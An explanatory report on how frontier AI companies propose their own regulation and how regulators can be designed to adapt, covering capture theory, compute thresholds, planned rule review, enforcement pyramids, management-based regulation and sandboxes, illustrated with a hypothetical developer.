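# How AI companies propose their own regulation, and how to design a regulator that keeps up with AI

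## What an AI regulator does and how companies propose rules to one

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to set, check or enforce rules on the companies that build AI systems. Since 2023, most of the debate has been about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the successive models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The few companies that can build such a model, called frontier developers, have also been among the most active in proposing how governments should regulate them.

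A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. A list of names would soon go out of date, so drafters have often used a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Before training starts, a developer can estimate this number from the size of the model and the amount of data, even though nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But training compute only loosely tracks danger, and a more efficient training method can put a dangerous model below the threshold.

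Drafters must also decide where to write the number down. The European Union put its figure in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, its general statute on AI, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes. Changing a number in a statute normally takes another statute, unless the legislature gives somebody the power to update it. Companies care how high the number is. In interviews on industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), one expert described attempts to raise the Act's thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

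### Statutes, agency rules, standards and promises

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the US federal system, both houses of Congress have to agree on the text, and the president normally signs it. Changing a sentence later requires repeating this process, which has no set timetable.

Congress often leaves the details to an agency, partly because the agency has the technical staff to work them out. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that the resulting rules can bind companies as firmly as a statute does. The agency can revise them without a vote in Congress. To issue or revise a rule, it has to follow a procedure called rulemaking. It publishes a proposed rule, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, reviews the comments, and publishes a final version with its reasons and responses.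 The final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later.

Those two waits total about two months, but the rest of the work takes longer. The agency has to draft the rule and answer objections, and a White House office reviews significant rules before both the proposal and the final text. A court can then strike down the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or went beyond its statute, and Congress can overturn it through a fast-track resolution. An agency may go straight to a final rule where the full procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

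A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree how to do or measure something, such as how to test whether a model stays reliable under attack. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how the EU makes one. The European Commission sends a request to the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, naming the legal provisions that the standard should support. A joint committee drafts the text, Commission-appointed consultants check that each requirement matches a provision of the law, and the national standards bodies vote. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but a company that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so it doesn't have to defend its own method in detail.

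The EU's first set of AI standards has come slowly, even though standards ought to be easier to revise than statutes. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for them in May 2023. Their final report to the Commission was due by 30 April 2025, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025). In January 2026, some 17 months after the AI Act entered into force, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) still described the set as incomplete. Part of the difficulty is technical. A standard depends on a test that two laboratories can run with the same result, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input.

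A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without being legally required to. The company can change it quickly, and breaking it does some damage to the company's reputation but has few other consequences unless a law attaches a penalty. The most important example is the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A statute can make such a promise enforceable by requiring every frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer may still write and revise its framework, but the government can punish it for ignoring what the framework says.

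In the United States, state legislatures also pass statutes, but federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes its forms. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate, say, the safety testing of frontier models. Courts can also infer preemption, either because federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves states no room, or because state and federal law conflict. They would conflict, for example, if a state required a developer to publish test results that federal law required it to keep secret. Supporters of broad preemption argue that it makes rules uniform and draws on the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that they are closer to their voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal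 rules fail to protect. The dispute matters for AI because a federal statute that preempted state law and required little would leave companies with fewer duties than before.

### What a regulator can do

A hypothetical case shows how much regulators differ in strength. A company called Harrow plans to release a model in three weeks. In Harrow's tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in hospital software in 12 of 100 attempts. Harrow has added a filter that refuses such requests and believes it is good enough. If there is no regulator, outsiders learn about the model on launch day, and they learn about the test results only if Harrow chooses to publish them.

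The mildest power is to demand information. With it, officials could obtain the test results and the record of Harrow's attempts to defeat its own filter. The launch would go ahead on schedule, but officials could warn hospitals and judge whether the risk calls for further rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes the second benefit to openness about developers' safety practices.

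Every stronger power depends on this one, and it can fail at the first step, which is establishing that the law covers a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that officials need facts about the model's training compute, capabilities and use to establish this, but may have no authority to compel those facts until they have done so. The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally. New York's frontier AI law partly solves it by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California's SB 53 has no such register, so officials there have to identify the developers themselves. Neither law lets officials see what a company ordinarily does with its internal models.

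A regulator sets standards before Harrow has anything to release. It could require every frontier developer to have outsiders attack its filters using a specified method, and it could set a maximum acceptable failure rate. Harrow and its competitors would have had to run that test before choosing a launch date.

A regulator with the power to order corrections uses it on one company at a time. If Harrow's filter failed, officials could order the company to repair and retest the filter within ten days. The public might be using the model in the meantime unless the order also suspended the launch.

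Large enough fines deter companies from ignoring such orders. A company compares what it would gain by ignoring an order with the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If Harrow expects to earn $60 million by launching before a rival, and thinks it has a one in three chance of being fined, any fine below $180 million still leaves it expecting a gain from launching early. A fine also comes after the violation, so it does little for a hospital that has already been harmed.

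Under licensing, by contrast, an activity is forbidden until the regulator approves it. Harrow would have to persuade officials that the model was safe, and the company would be delayed for as long as they took to decide. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) notes that US agencies already license broadcasters, nuclear reactors and aircraft. It also warns that licences tend to entrench their holders, since a newcomer needs the regulator's approval before it can compete for customers.

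Blocking power is legal authority to prevent or end the release or use of a model. A licensing agency has this power because it can refuse or withdraw a licence. A regulator can also have blocking power without a licensing system, in which case Harrow may launch its model unless officials act in time. The power also covers models already in use, so officials could still shut off Harrow's model after a hospital attack in its second month. Blocking power would do little if Harrow had published the model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it, because officials could not recall the copies.

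How much officials must do before a launch depends on who can order a halt. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In the Harrow case, officials would have three weeks to understand the model and convince a court. An agency that could issue the order itself would only need to understand the model before the launch, though Harrow could still challenge the order afterwards.

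### How a company's proposal reaches the government

The most visible way for companies to propose rules is to testify before a legislative committee. Testimony is public, and members can press the witness, but it is rarely long enough to settle the wording of a rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Brookings reports that Senator Richard Durbin called it "historic" for large corporations to come and plead for regulation.

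Companies also answer official requests for comment. An agency publishes its questions or draft rule in a docket, a public file where anyone may submit a reply. In rulemaking, the agency must consider the replies but need not act on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

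In a policy paper, by contrast, the company chooses which topics to address. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers and found that Meta's did not mention external audits, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all discussed. A letter on a pending bill leaves less room for omission, because the company is asking the bill's sponsor, or the governor who must sign it, to change particular clauses. A reader can then check whether the letter agrees with the company's general statements.

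The most detailed proposal a company can make is a draft bill. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, but a company can supply the full text, with definitions, deadlines and exceptions already chosen. That precision also helps critics. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after Anthropic's draft leaked in October 2026, AI safety advocates argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the draft.

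The least noticed way for a company to propose rules is to take a seat on a body that writes standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* counts more than 1,000 experts who have contributed to the EU's AI standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the committee's members come largely from industry, and that many academics and civil society groups lack the money to take part or do not know that they can. The Commission may write binding technical specifications itself only if the standards process fails. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports a concern that the finished standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms. A company that can spare staff for years of committee work can therefore influence what compliance requires long after the public debate over the statute has ended.

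### Why legislators want the companies' help

Developers know things about their models that officials cannot find out for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives training data, safety problems found during development, and internal test results as examples, and says that much of this information is undisclosed. A legislator who drafts a testing rule without it may require a test that no laboratory can run, or one that every model passes. Wei and colleagues therefore treat some industry participation as inevitable and desirable.

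The same knowledge is a hazard when the company that holds it helps write the rule. Suppose Harrow knows that its filter works against single questions but fails in long conversations. It could propose a standard that tests only single questions. The proposal would be technically sound for what it covered, but officials couldn't see what it left out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names this information gap, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, as a condition that makes regulatory capture (when a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense) more likely.

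In a study of 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society organizations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses themselves. These results are evidence against the idea that companies gain influence by overwhelming agencies with technical literature. They are weaker evidence about the advantage that matters most here, which is what companies know from unpublished tests, because citation counts don't measure that knowledge, whether a company shares it with the agency or withholds it.

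AI companies began proposing rules for frontier models in 2023. The first contested state bills, the EU's AI Act and a change of federal administration followed over the next two years. From June 2026 the companies' proposals became more detailed, and they came alongside White House reviews of new models and rival bills in Congress. The federal designs were still proposals in early December 2026, and a new Congress was due in January.

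## Why companies propose rules before they are bound

A company that proposes rules for itself offers to take on costs that no law yet imposes. Economists and political scientists tried to explain similar behaviour in railways, airlines and chemicals long before frontier AI models existed. Some of their explanations are unflattering. The company may want a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself, or a weak rule that prevents a strong one. Other explanations are benign. The two kinds lead to different expectations about what the company will do once a legislature takes up its proposal.

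### Rules that keep competitors out

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries want to use the state's power to force people to act, which no company has. He listed four things they ask for: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and price-fixing backed by law.

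An industry can gain more from keeping out competitors than from receiving money. US oil refiners had obtained quotas on imported oil that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. Stigler argued that they preferred quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. Voters rarely stop such arrangements, because each voter loses little and would have to spend time learning about them. The industry gains a great deal and will work to replace legislators who refuse to support it.

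A rule can hurt competitors without keeping them out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analysed how a firm can drive out competitors by making their business more expensive. Suppose a safety audit costs $10 million a year whatever the size of the company. Harrow, the invented developer in the hospital example, has revenue of $2 billion and would spend 0.5% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Harrow might therefore support the audit even if it did nothing for safety. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) applied this reasoning to AI soon after the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had asked for more regulation, and warned that the resulting rules could entrench their companies.

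Stigler thought that politics limits what an industry can get from regulation. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Official procedures also cause delay and give outsiders a say in the industry's affairs. A large AI company that asks Congress for a licensing agency therefore can't count on getting the agency it described.

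His evidence was also mixed. In the early 1930s, states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railways had more to fear from them, which fits his theory. But the limits were looser where the roads were better, as they would be if legislatures wanted to protect their highways. On the licensing of occupations, he admitted that his results were "not robust". An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls the "as a rule" claim false but accepts that it holds in some important cases.

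### What it takes to show capture

Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, a phrase he never used in it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that observers had since come to find capture almost everywhere. They reserved the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To show this, an investigator has to do three things:

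- state what the public interest requires, in a form that somebody could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Evidence that a company benefits from a rule does not meet this test, because every rule leaves somebody better off. For example, large textile firms stopped asking the government to change a federal limit on cotton dust after they complied with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred from their silence that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing US policy could also explain why the rule didn't change.

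Evidence of motive isn't enough to prove regulatory capture either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railway regulator. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows what one interested lawyer expected the Commission to do, and that proving capture still requires checking what the Commission did.

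This test is hard to pass. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest, but even there they find proof of the industry's intent and action hard to find. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases. It also suits historians better than legislators, who have to judge a company's draft bill before it has changed any policy. A proposal that nobody has adopted can't yet count as capture under this definition, however self-serving it is.

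Their distinction between degrees of capture is more useful to a legislator. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. If Harrow's $10 million audit catches dangerous models, legislators should keep it and address its effect on start-ups by subsidising or exempting them.

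Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, a form that Stigler largely overlooked, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of acquiring it. Preemption is one way to do this. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. An AI company that sought a light federal statute to displace stricter state laws would fit this pattern much better than Stigler's.

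Groups other than AI companies also have a reason to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, health care, education and media companies among the groups whose income AI may threaten. A developer could oppose a powerful agency for fear that these groups would use it to keep AI out of their markets.

### Doing just enough to forestall a law

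Stigler's theory explains why companies ask for regulation, but companies also restrain themselves when no law requires it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000) modelled this self-restraint as a way to forestall regulation. The paper uses the word "preempt" for this, which is unrelated to federal law preempting state law.

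Their model of pollution control has three stages. Firms first decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise for a stricter rule. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets one. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. Organising takes a lot of work, because people have to learn about the harm, find a remedy and agree on a strategy. A voluntary measure spares them that work, so firms can cut pollution by less than the law would require and still leave consumers with no reason to organise.

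Suppose a law on AI testing would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign to pass it would cost 30. If Harrow voluntarily adopts a measure worth 70, the public has no reason to campaign, because the law would also leave it with 70 after the cost of the campaign. If a scandal then angers the public and cuts the cost of a campaign to 10, the law would be worth 90 after that cost, and Harrow must offer a measure worth 90 to prevent a campaign.

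If a campaign cost more than 100, nobody would fight even if Harrow offered nothing. If it cost almost nothing, Harrow would have to offer nearly as much as the law, and might prefer to lobby against the law and risk losing. The example also assumes that campaigns always succeed. With an even chance of success and the original cost of 30, a campaign would be worth only 20 on average (half of 100, minus 30), so a measure worth 20 would be enough.

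In the full model, consumers can end up better off, not just no worse off. The voluntary measure is binding, so consumers could keep it and still campaign for more, and firms have to offer enough to make that unattractive too. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that when firms forestall a law, both firms and consumers end up better off than if the firms had done nothing and the two sides had fought. This holds as long as neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. The comparison is with the law that politics would have produced, which in their model is weaker than the best law for society, partly because each consumer leaves the campaigning to others.

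They also looked for evidence that firms restrain themselves more when regulation is more likely. From 1987 to 1992, US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent, although no rule limited them. A 1986 law had required factories to report their releases, which made it easier for campaigners to find the polluters. Releases per dollar of goods were lower in states with more conservation group members per resident, which the economists used as a measure of the threat of regulation. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5 percent of the average. The pattern fits the model, but there are no figures from before 1987 for comparison. Investors also marked down firms' shares when the data came out, so those firms had a reason to cut releases even if no law was coming.

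The argument that the public does well depends on the measure being binding, as it is when a firm has built cleaner equipment into its factory. But a company can usually withdraw a promise to test AI models. Suppose Harrow offers its 90, the campaigners stop, and two years later people have forgotten the scandal. If a new campaign would now cost 60, the law is worth only 40 after costs, and Harrow can cut its measure from 90 to 40 without provoking another campaign.

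It also fails when the measure comes with a ban on stronger rules. Suppose that Harrow persuades Congress to pass a testing law that is worth 40 to campaigners and preempts state law. Before, campaigners could have won the stronger law, worth 100 to them, in a state at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 70. Now they would have to persuade Congress to amend the statute at a cost of, say, 80, for a net gain of only 20. They therefore settle for 40, though Harrow would have had to offer them 70 without the ban.

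Sometimes companies have no stronger law to forestall. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines voluntary agreements that a government uses because political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible. Such agreements are weak, but they may be the only protection available.

### Why a careful company might want a law

Precautions take time, and a company that takes them alone may lose customers to one that does not. Suppose Harrow and a rival would earn 50 each if they launched together. A thorough test costs Harrow 5 and saves it 10 in avoided accidents, but it delays the launch. If only Harrow tests, the rival reaches customers first and Harrow earns 30 from the launch, or 35 after adding the test's net benefit of 5. Harrow gets 50 if neither company tests and 55 if a law makes both test. It would therefore skip the test while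 sincerely asking for a law that required it. This behavior doesn't prove hypocrisy, because a company that wanted to be careful but would lose money by testing alone would do the same.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that voluntary measures forestall a law in fewer circumstances when firms can't coordinate, because each firm would rather let the others pay for them. A statute avoids this problem because no firm can opt out.

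Companies also want to know what the law will be. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that technology companies now often seek regulation to reduce risk and legal uncertainty, and cites the patchwork of state privacy bills as evidence. An AI developer may spend months training a model and then start selling it in every state on the same day, so it might reasonably prefer one strict rule it can plan for to several mild ones that conflict or keep changing.

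Some executives believe that advanced AI is dangerous, which gives them a reason to support rules that cost their companies money. The economic models leave out this motive because the firms in them care only about profit. Sincere executives may still propose bad rules, since those who think their own company is the most careful will naturally favour rules modelled on what it already does. Officials who deal with them every week may come to share their assumptions, which Carpenter and Moss, following the legal scholar James Kwak, call cultural capture. But Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if the companies had deliberately set out to gain at the public's expense.

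Companies also have smaller motives. Innes and Sam (2008) mention avoiding liability, boycotts and inspections, and Maxwell and colleagues add reassuring customers and pleasing employees. These motives explain voluntary promises better than requests for legislation, because a promise can win over customers and staff without any law. They would be a more likely explanation if a company publicised its precautions but showed little interest in a bill to require them, and a less likely one if it spent money and called in political favours to get the bill passed.

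### Conduct that would tell the motives apart

Outsiders can compare what a company asks for with what it does when a bill is close to passing, though few of them can observe its motives.

| Motive | Conduct that would count for it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | The company seeks licences or costly fixed duties that also cover small developers, and resists exemptions for them. | It proposes rules that cover only itself and its largest competitors. |
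| Forestalling a stronger law | It offers more when a bill gains support and less when the bill fails, or asks for a ban on stronger state rules in return for duties it already meets. | It keeps pressing for a binding law after the threat has passed, and lets states go further. |
| Binding rivals to the same precautions | It supports penalties and inspections that apply equally to every developer of comparable models, itself included. | It opposes a bill that would bind all its main competitors to precautions it says it wants. |
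| Predictable law | It accepts demanding duties if they are clear and uniform. | It wants to stop states from regulating but resists any federal duty in their place. |
| Belief that the risks are severe | It supports rules that could delay or block its own next model. | It seeks exemptions for its own most capable models. |

Several of these signs fit more than one motive. A rule that covers only the largest developers spares start-ups today, but it may deter a start-up that is about to catch up. A company that drops a precaution when a competitor launches may have stopped caring about the risk, or it may be like Harrow, which would run tests if its rival had to run them too.

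The changes a company requests in a bill can reveal more about its motives than whether it supports the bill. If Harrow asks a legislature to delete a clause that gives officials blocking power, it may want a weaker law, or it may doubt that the officials could judge a model. If it doubts their competence, it should be willing to support giving the same power to a better-staffed agency or a court. If it offers no substitute and opposes the ones others suggest, forestalling becomes the more likely explanation. Lobbying records and interviews help because a company's private requests may differ from its public letter.

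## How regulators have been built to keep up with changing technology

Even a legislature that has judged a company's motives correctly has to write rules for a technology whose harms it does not fully know. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In Genus and Stirling's restatement (*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), a technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and costly. One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct the controls. Harrow, for example, could withdraw its model in the first week without much trouble. Two years later, hospitals might have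 dismissed the staff who used to do the model's work, and the hospitals would join Harrow in fighting a withdrawal.

Collingridge wanted decisions to be easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His recommendations included keeping alternatives available and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. For example, hospitals that use two competing models can stop using one. Regulators have also tried to make their rules easy to correct, with mixed success.

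### How a compute threshold ages

A rule can go out of date while its wording stays the same. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that on the day a legislature adopts this figure, a developer needs 10^26 FLOP to train a model that can break into hospital software, and that better training methods then reduce the compute needed to a third each year. After about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), a developer can train an equally dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the original compute, and the law doesn't cover it. If the compute needed falls to a sixth each year, this takes only 1.3 years.

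Threefold is close to a widely used estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range of five to fourteen months corresponds to an annual fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold, so sixfold is just beyond the fast end. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the gains depend heavily on the size of the model, and that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. A legislature therefore can't safely rely on a formula that lowers the threshold by the same factor every year.

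The threshold can also become too low. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with 10^26 FLOP, and some of those models may be no more dangerous than ones already on sale. Duties meant for a few frontier developers would then apply to many smaller companies.

### Revising rules on purpose

A statute can state a goal and leave such numbers to an agency. The US Clean Air Act, for example, has the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on six air pollutants to protect health, and lets it revise them through rulemaking. The EPA's early limit on airborne particles covered everything suspended in the air, because policymakers were worried about visible black smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5.

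But agencies often leave old rules alone. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found that US presidents since Carter had repeatedly ordered agencies to review existing rules, with little visible result. In 1992, for example, President George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to examine all of its rules. One of his senior advisers later struggled to name specific changes that had followed.

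McCray and colleagues then looked for programmes that did better. They used the term "planned adaptation" only for cases where the government had committed in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. They assembled 32 US initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, and found that only five met both requirements.

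Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. A few agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, while others had gathered evidence but left the rules unchanged. The federal highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed did not know of anyone using them to adjust a rule. The search was informal and covered one country, so the researchers may have missed some successes.

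The five programmes that passed dealt with air pollutants, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Congress required the EPA to review each air standard every five years. The agency missed this schedule and began several reviews only after lawsuits led courts to order them. It still completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Congress also funded extra research on airborne particles, which grew into a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues consider such research a key advantage of planned adaptation, because few people will fund research on a question the government treats as closed.

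In aviation, accidents prompt the reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Congress made the Board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the Board's advice. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule, so that pressure over the decision has less influence on the findings.

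Agencies had not asked for these arrangements, and in the most prominent cases Congress or other outsiders pushed for them. McCray and colleagues give several reasons for the agencies' reluctance. Forcing a company to obey a rule that may soon disappear seems unfair, an agency that keeps changing its mind loses authority, and some officials said they had no money to re-examine old rules. Companies may also prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that upsets their plans. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to revise its rules therefore has to require reviews and fund them.

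Compute thresholds also have to be updated often enough. If the compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year, a threshold left unchanged for five years would end up 243 times too high.

An expiry date puts more pressure on the legislature, because the rule disappears unless somebody renews it. Congress set one for the federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect against terrorist attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but the Senate did not, and it lapsed. Inspectors lost their authority even though the chemicals were as dangerous as before. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring the agency to confirm or replace a figure by a set date, and keeping the old figure in force until it does.

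### Escalating penalties

A regulator can also respond to new problems through enforcement, without first changing its rules. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to do this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes their best-known device, the enforcement pyramid. At the base, the regulator explains the purpose of a rule and tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and finally to criminal penalties or loss of a licence. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* explains that companies have a reason to cooperate at the base when they know the regulator can impose the penalties at the top.

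Suppose officials learn of a new way to defeat Harrow's filter. They could ask the company that afternoon to fix it, long before they could finish a rule about it. Harrow would have good reason to agree if the officials could later suspend the model.

Mascini (2013) writes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out, and suggests that officials liked the pyramid partly because it endorsed the professional autonomy they wanted. Escalating through several rounds also takes time. A warning letter may work on a company that files its test reports late, but it is a poor response to one that plans to publish a dangerous model's weights tomorrow. The top of the pyramid also won't deter Harrow if the only severe penalty is to shut off a model that hospitals can't do without. The regulator would need intermediate penalties that it could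 use without cutting off hospitals.

### Making companies plan their own controls

When officials can't specify in advance what a safe product looks like, they can require the company to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare this approach, called management-based regulation, with two more familiar ones, in which the regulator tells a company which technology to use or limits the harm the company causes.

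The US Department of Agriculture adopted such a rule for meat and poultry plants in 1996. Its inspectors had traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. The new rule required each plant to identify the hazards at every stage of processing and the points where it could control them. It then had to set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. A plant might choose a minimum cooking temperature and log every reading. Inspectors can examine both the plan and the log.

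Coglianese and Lazer argue that the approach is most justified when the harm is hard for the government to measure and the industry is varied or changing. Officials could simply limit a harm they could measure, and in a uniform, stable industry they could find one good method and require everyone to use it. Frontier AI largely meets both conditions. Officials can't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe the way they measure smoke from a chimney, and although the few developers use broadly similar methods, those methods change quickly.

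Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI in general. For example, they point out that banning race as a variable may not stop a model from discriminating, because the model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. They would instead make companies look for possible failures, attack their own models in tests, and keep monitoring them after release. They would still allow specific rules for well-understood risks, such as a rule that chatbots must offer a crisis line to users who ask about self-harm.

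The evidence that management-based rules reduce harm includes a study that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in states with prevention planning laws, and another that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food safety planning became compulsory. These results are encouraging, but researchers can measure pollution and illness every year. A developer's plan for preventing a catastrophe could look successful for years only because a catastrophe was unlikely in that time anyway.

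Companies may also write a plan only to satisfy the regulator. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them, but does not require them to follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think that planning alone can work where a company will profit from acting on what it finds. Where it won't, the regulator has to check both the plan and the company's conduct. That takes expertise, and in 2002 congressional auditors reported that meat inspectors often lacked the training to judge companies' plans. Private auditors can help, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

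Another difficulty is deciding how detailed the requirements should be. Inspectors can't consistently enforce a rule that requires only "appropriate" precautions, but a rule that lists every precaution leaves companies no freedom to find better ones. The regulator must also decide whether to approve plans before companies use them. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has many plants to cover and little money, checks processors' plans later. An AI regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, so it could review every plan in advance if it could hire people able to judge them.

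### Trying a product on a small scale

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on a limited number of customers for a limited time, under the regulator's supervision and sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial products in 2016, and accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in the first two rounds. Officials can learn about a product while it is still easy to change. But a small trial may not reveal harms that depend on scale, such as thousands of criminals using a model at once. A regulator that has spent months helping a company launch may also be reluctant to find fault with it.

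In the version of adaptive drug licensing that Oye (2016) outlined in *Lessons of the Past*, regulators approve a drug earlier, but only conditionally and only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. They then follow those patients through registries and electronic health records, and change the label and the licence as evidence comes in.

This works only if the evidence comes in. McCray and colleagues judged the FDA's older system for monitoring approved drugs to be weak, partly because it relied on busy doctors to suspect the drug when a patient reacted badly, question their own prescription and file a report. A regulator that let Harrow launch in five hospitals first would need a more dependable way to learn about failures.

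### Industry rules under government supervision

Google cited two US industry bodies, NERC and FINRA, as models when it proposed an AI regulator in June 2026. Each writes binding rules for its industry under the supervision of a federal agency.

NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, began in 1968 as a voluntary council of electricity companies. It set standards for keeping the grid stable but could not punish a company that ignored them. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down while a utility's alarm system was out of order. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A US–Canadian task force found that companies had violated NERC's standards and recommended making the standards mandatory.

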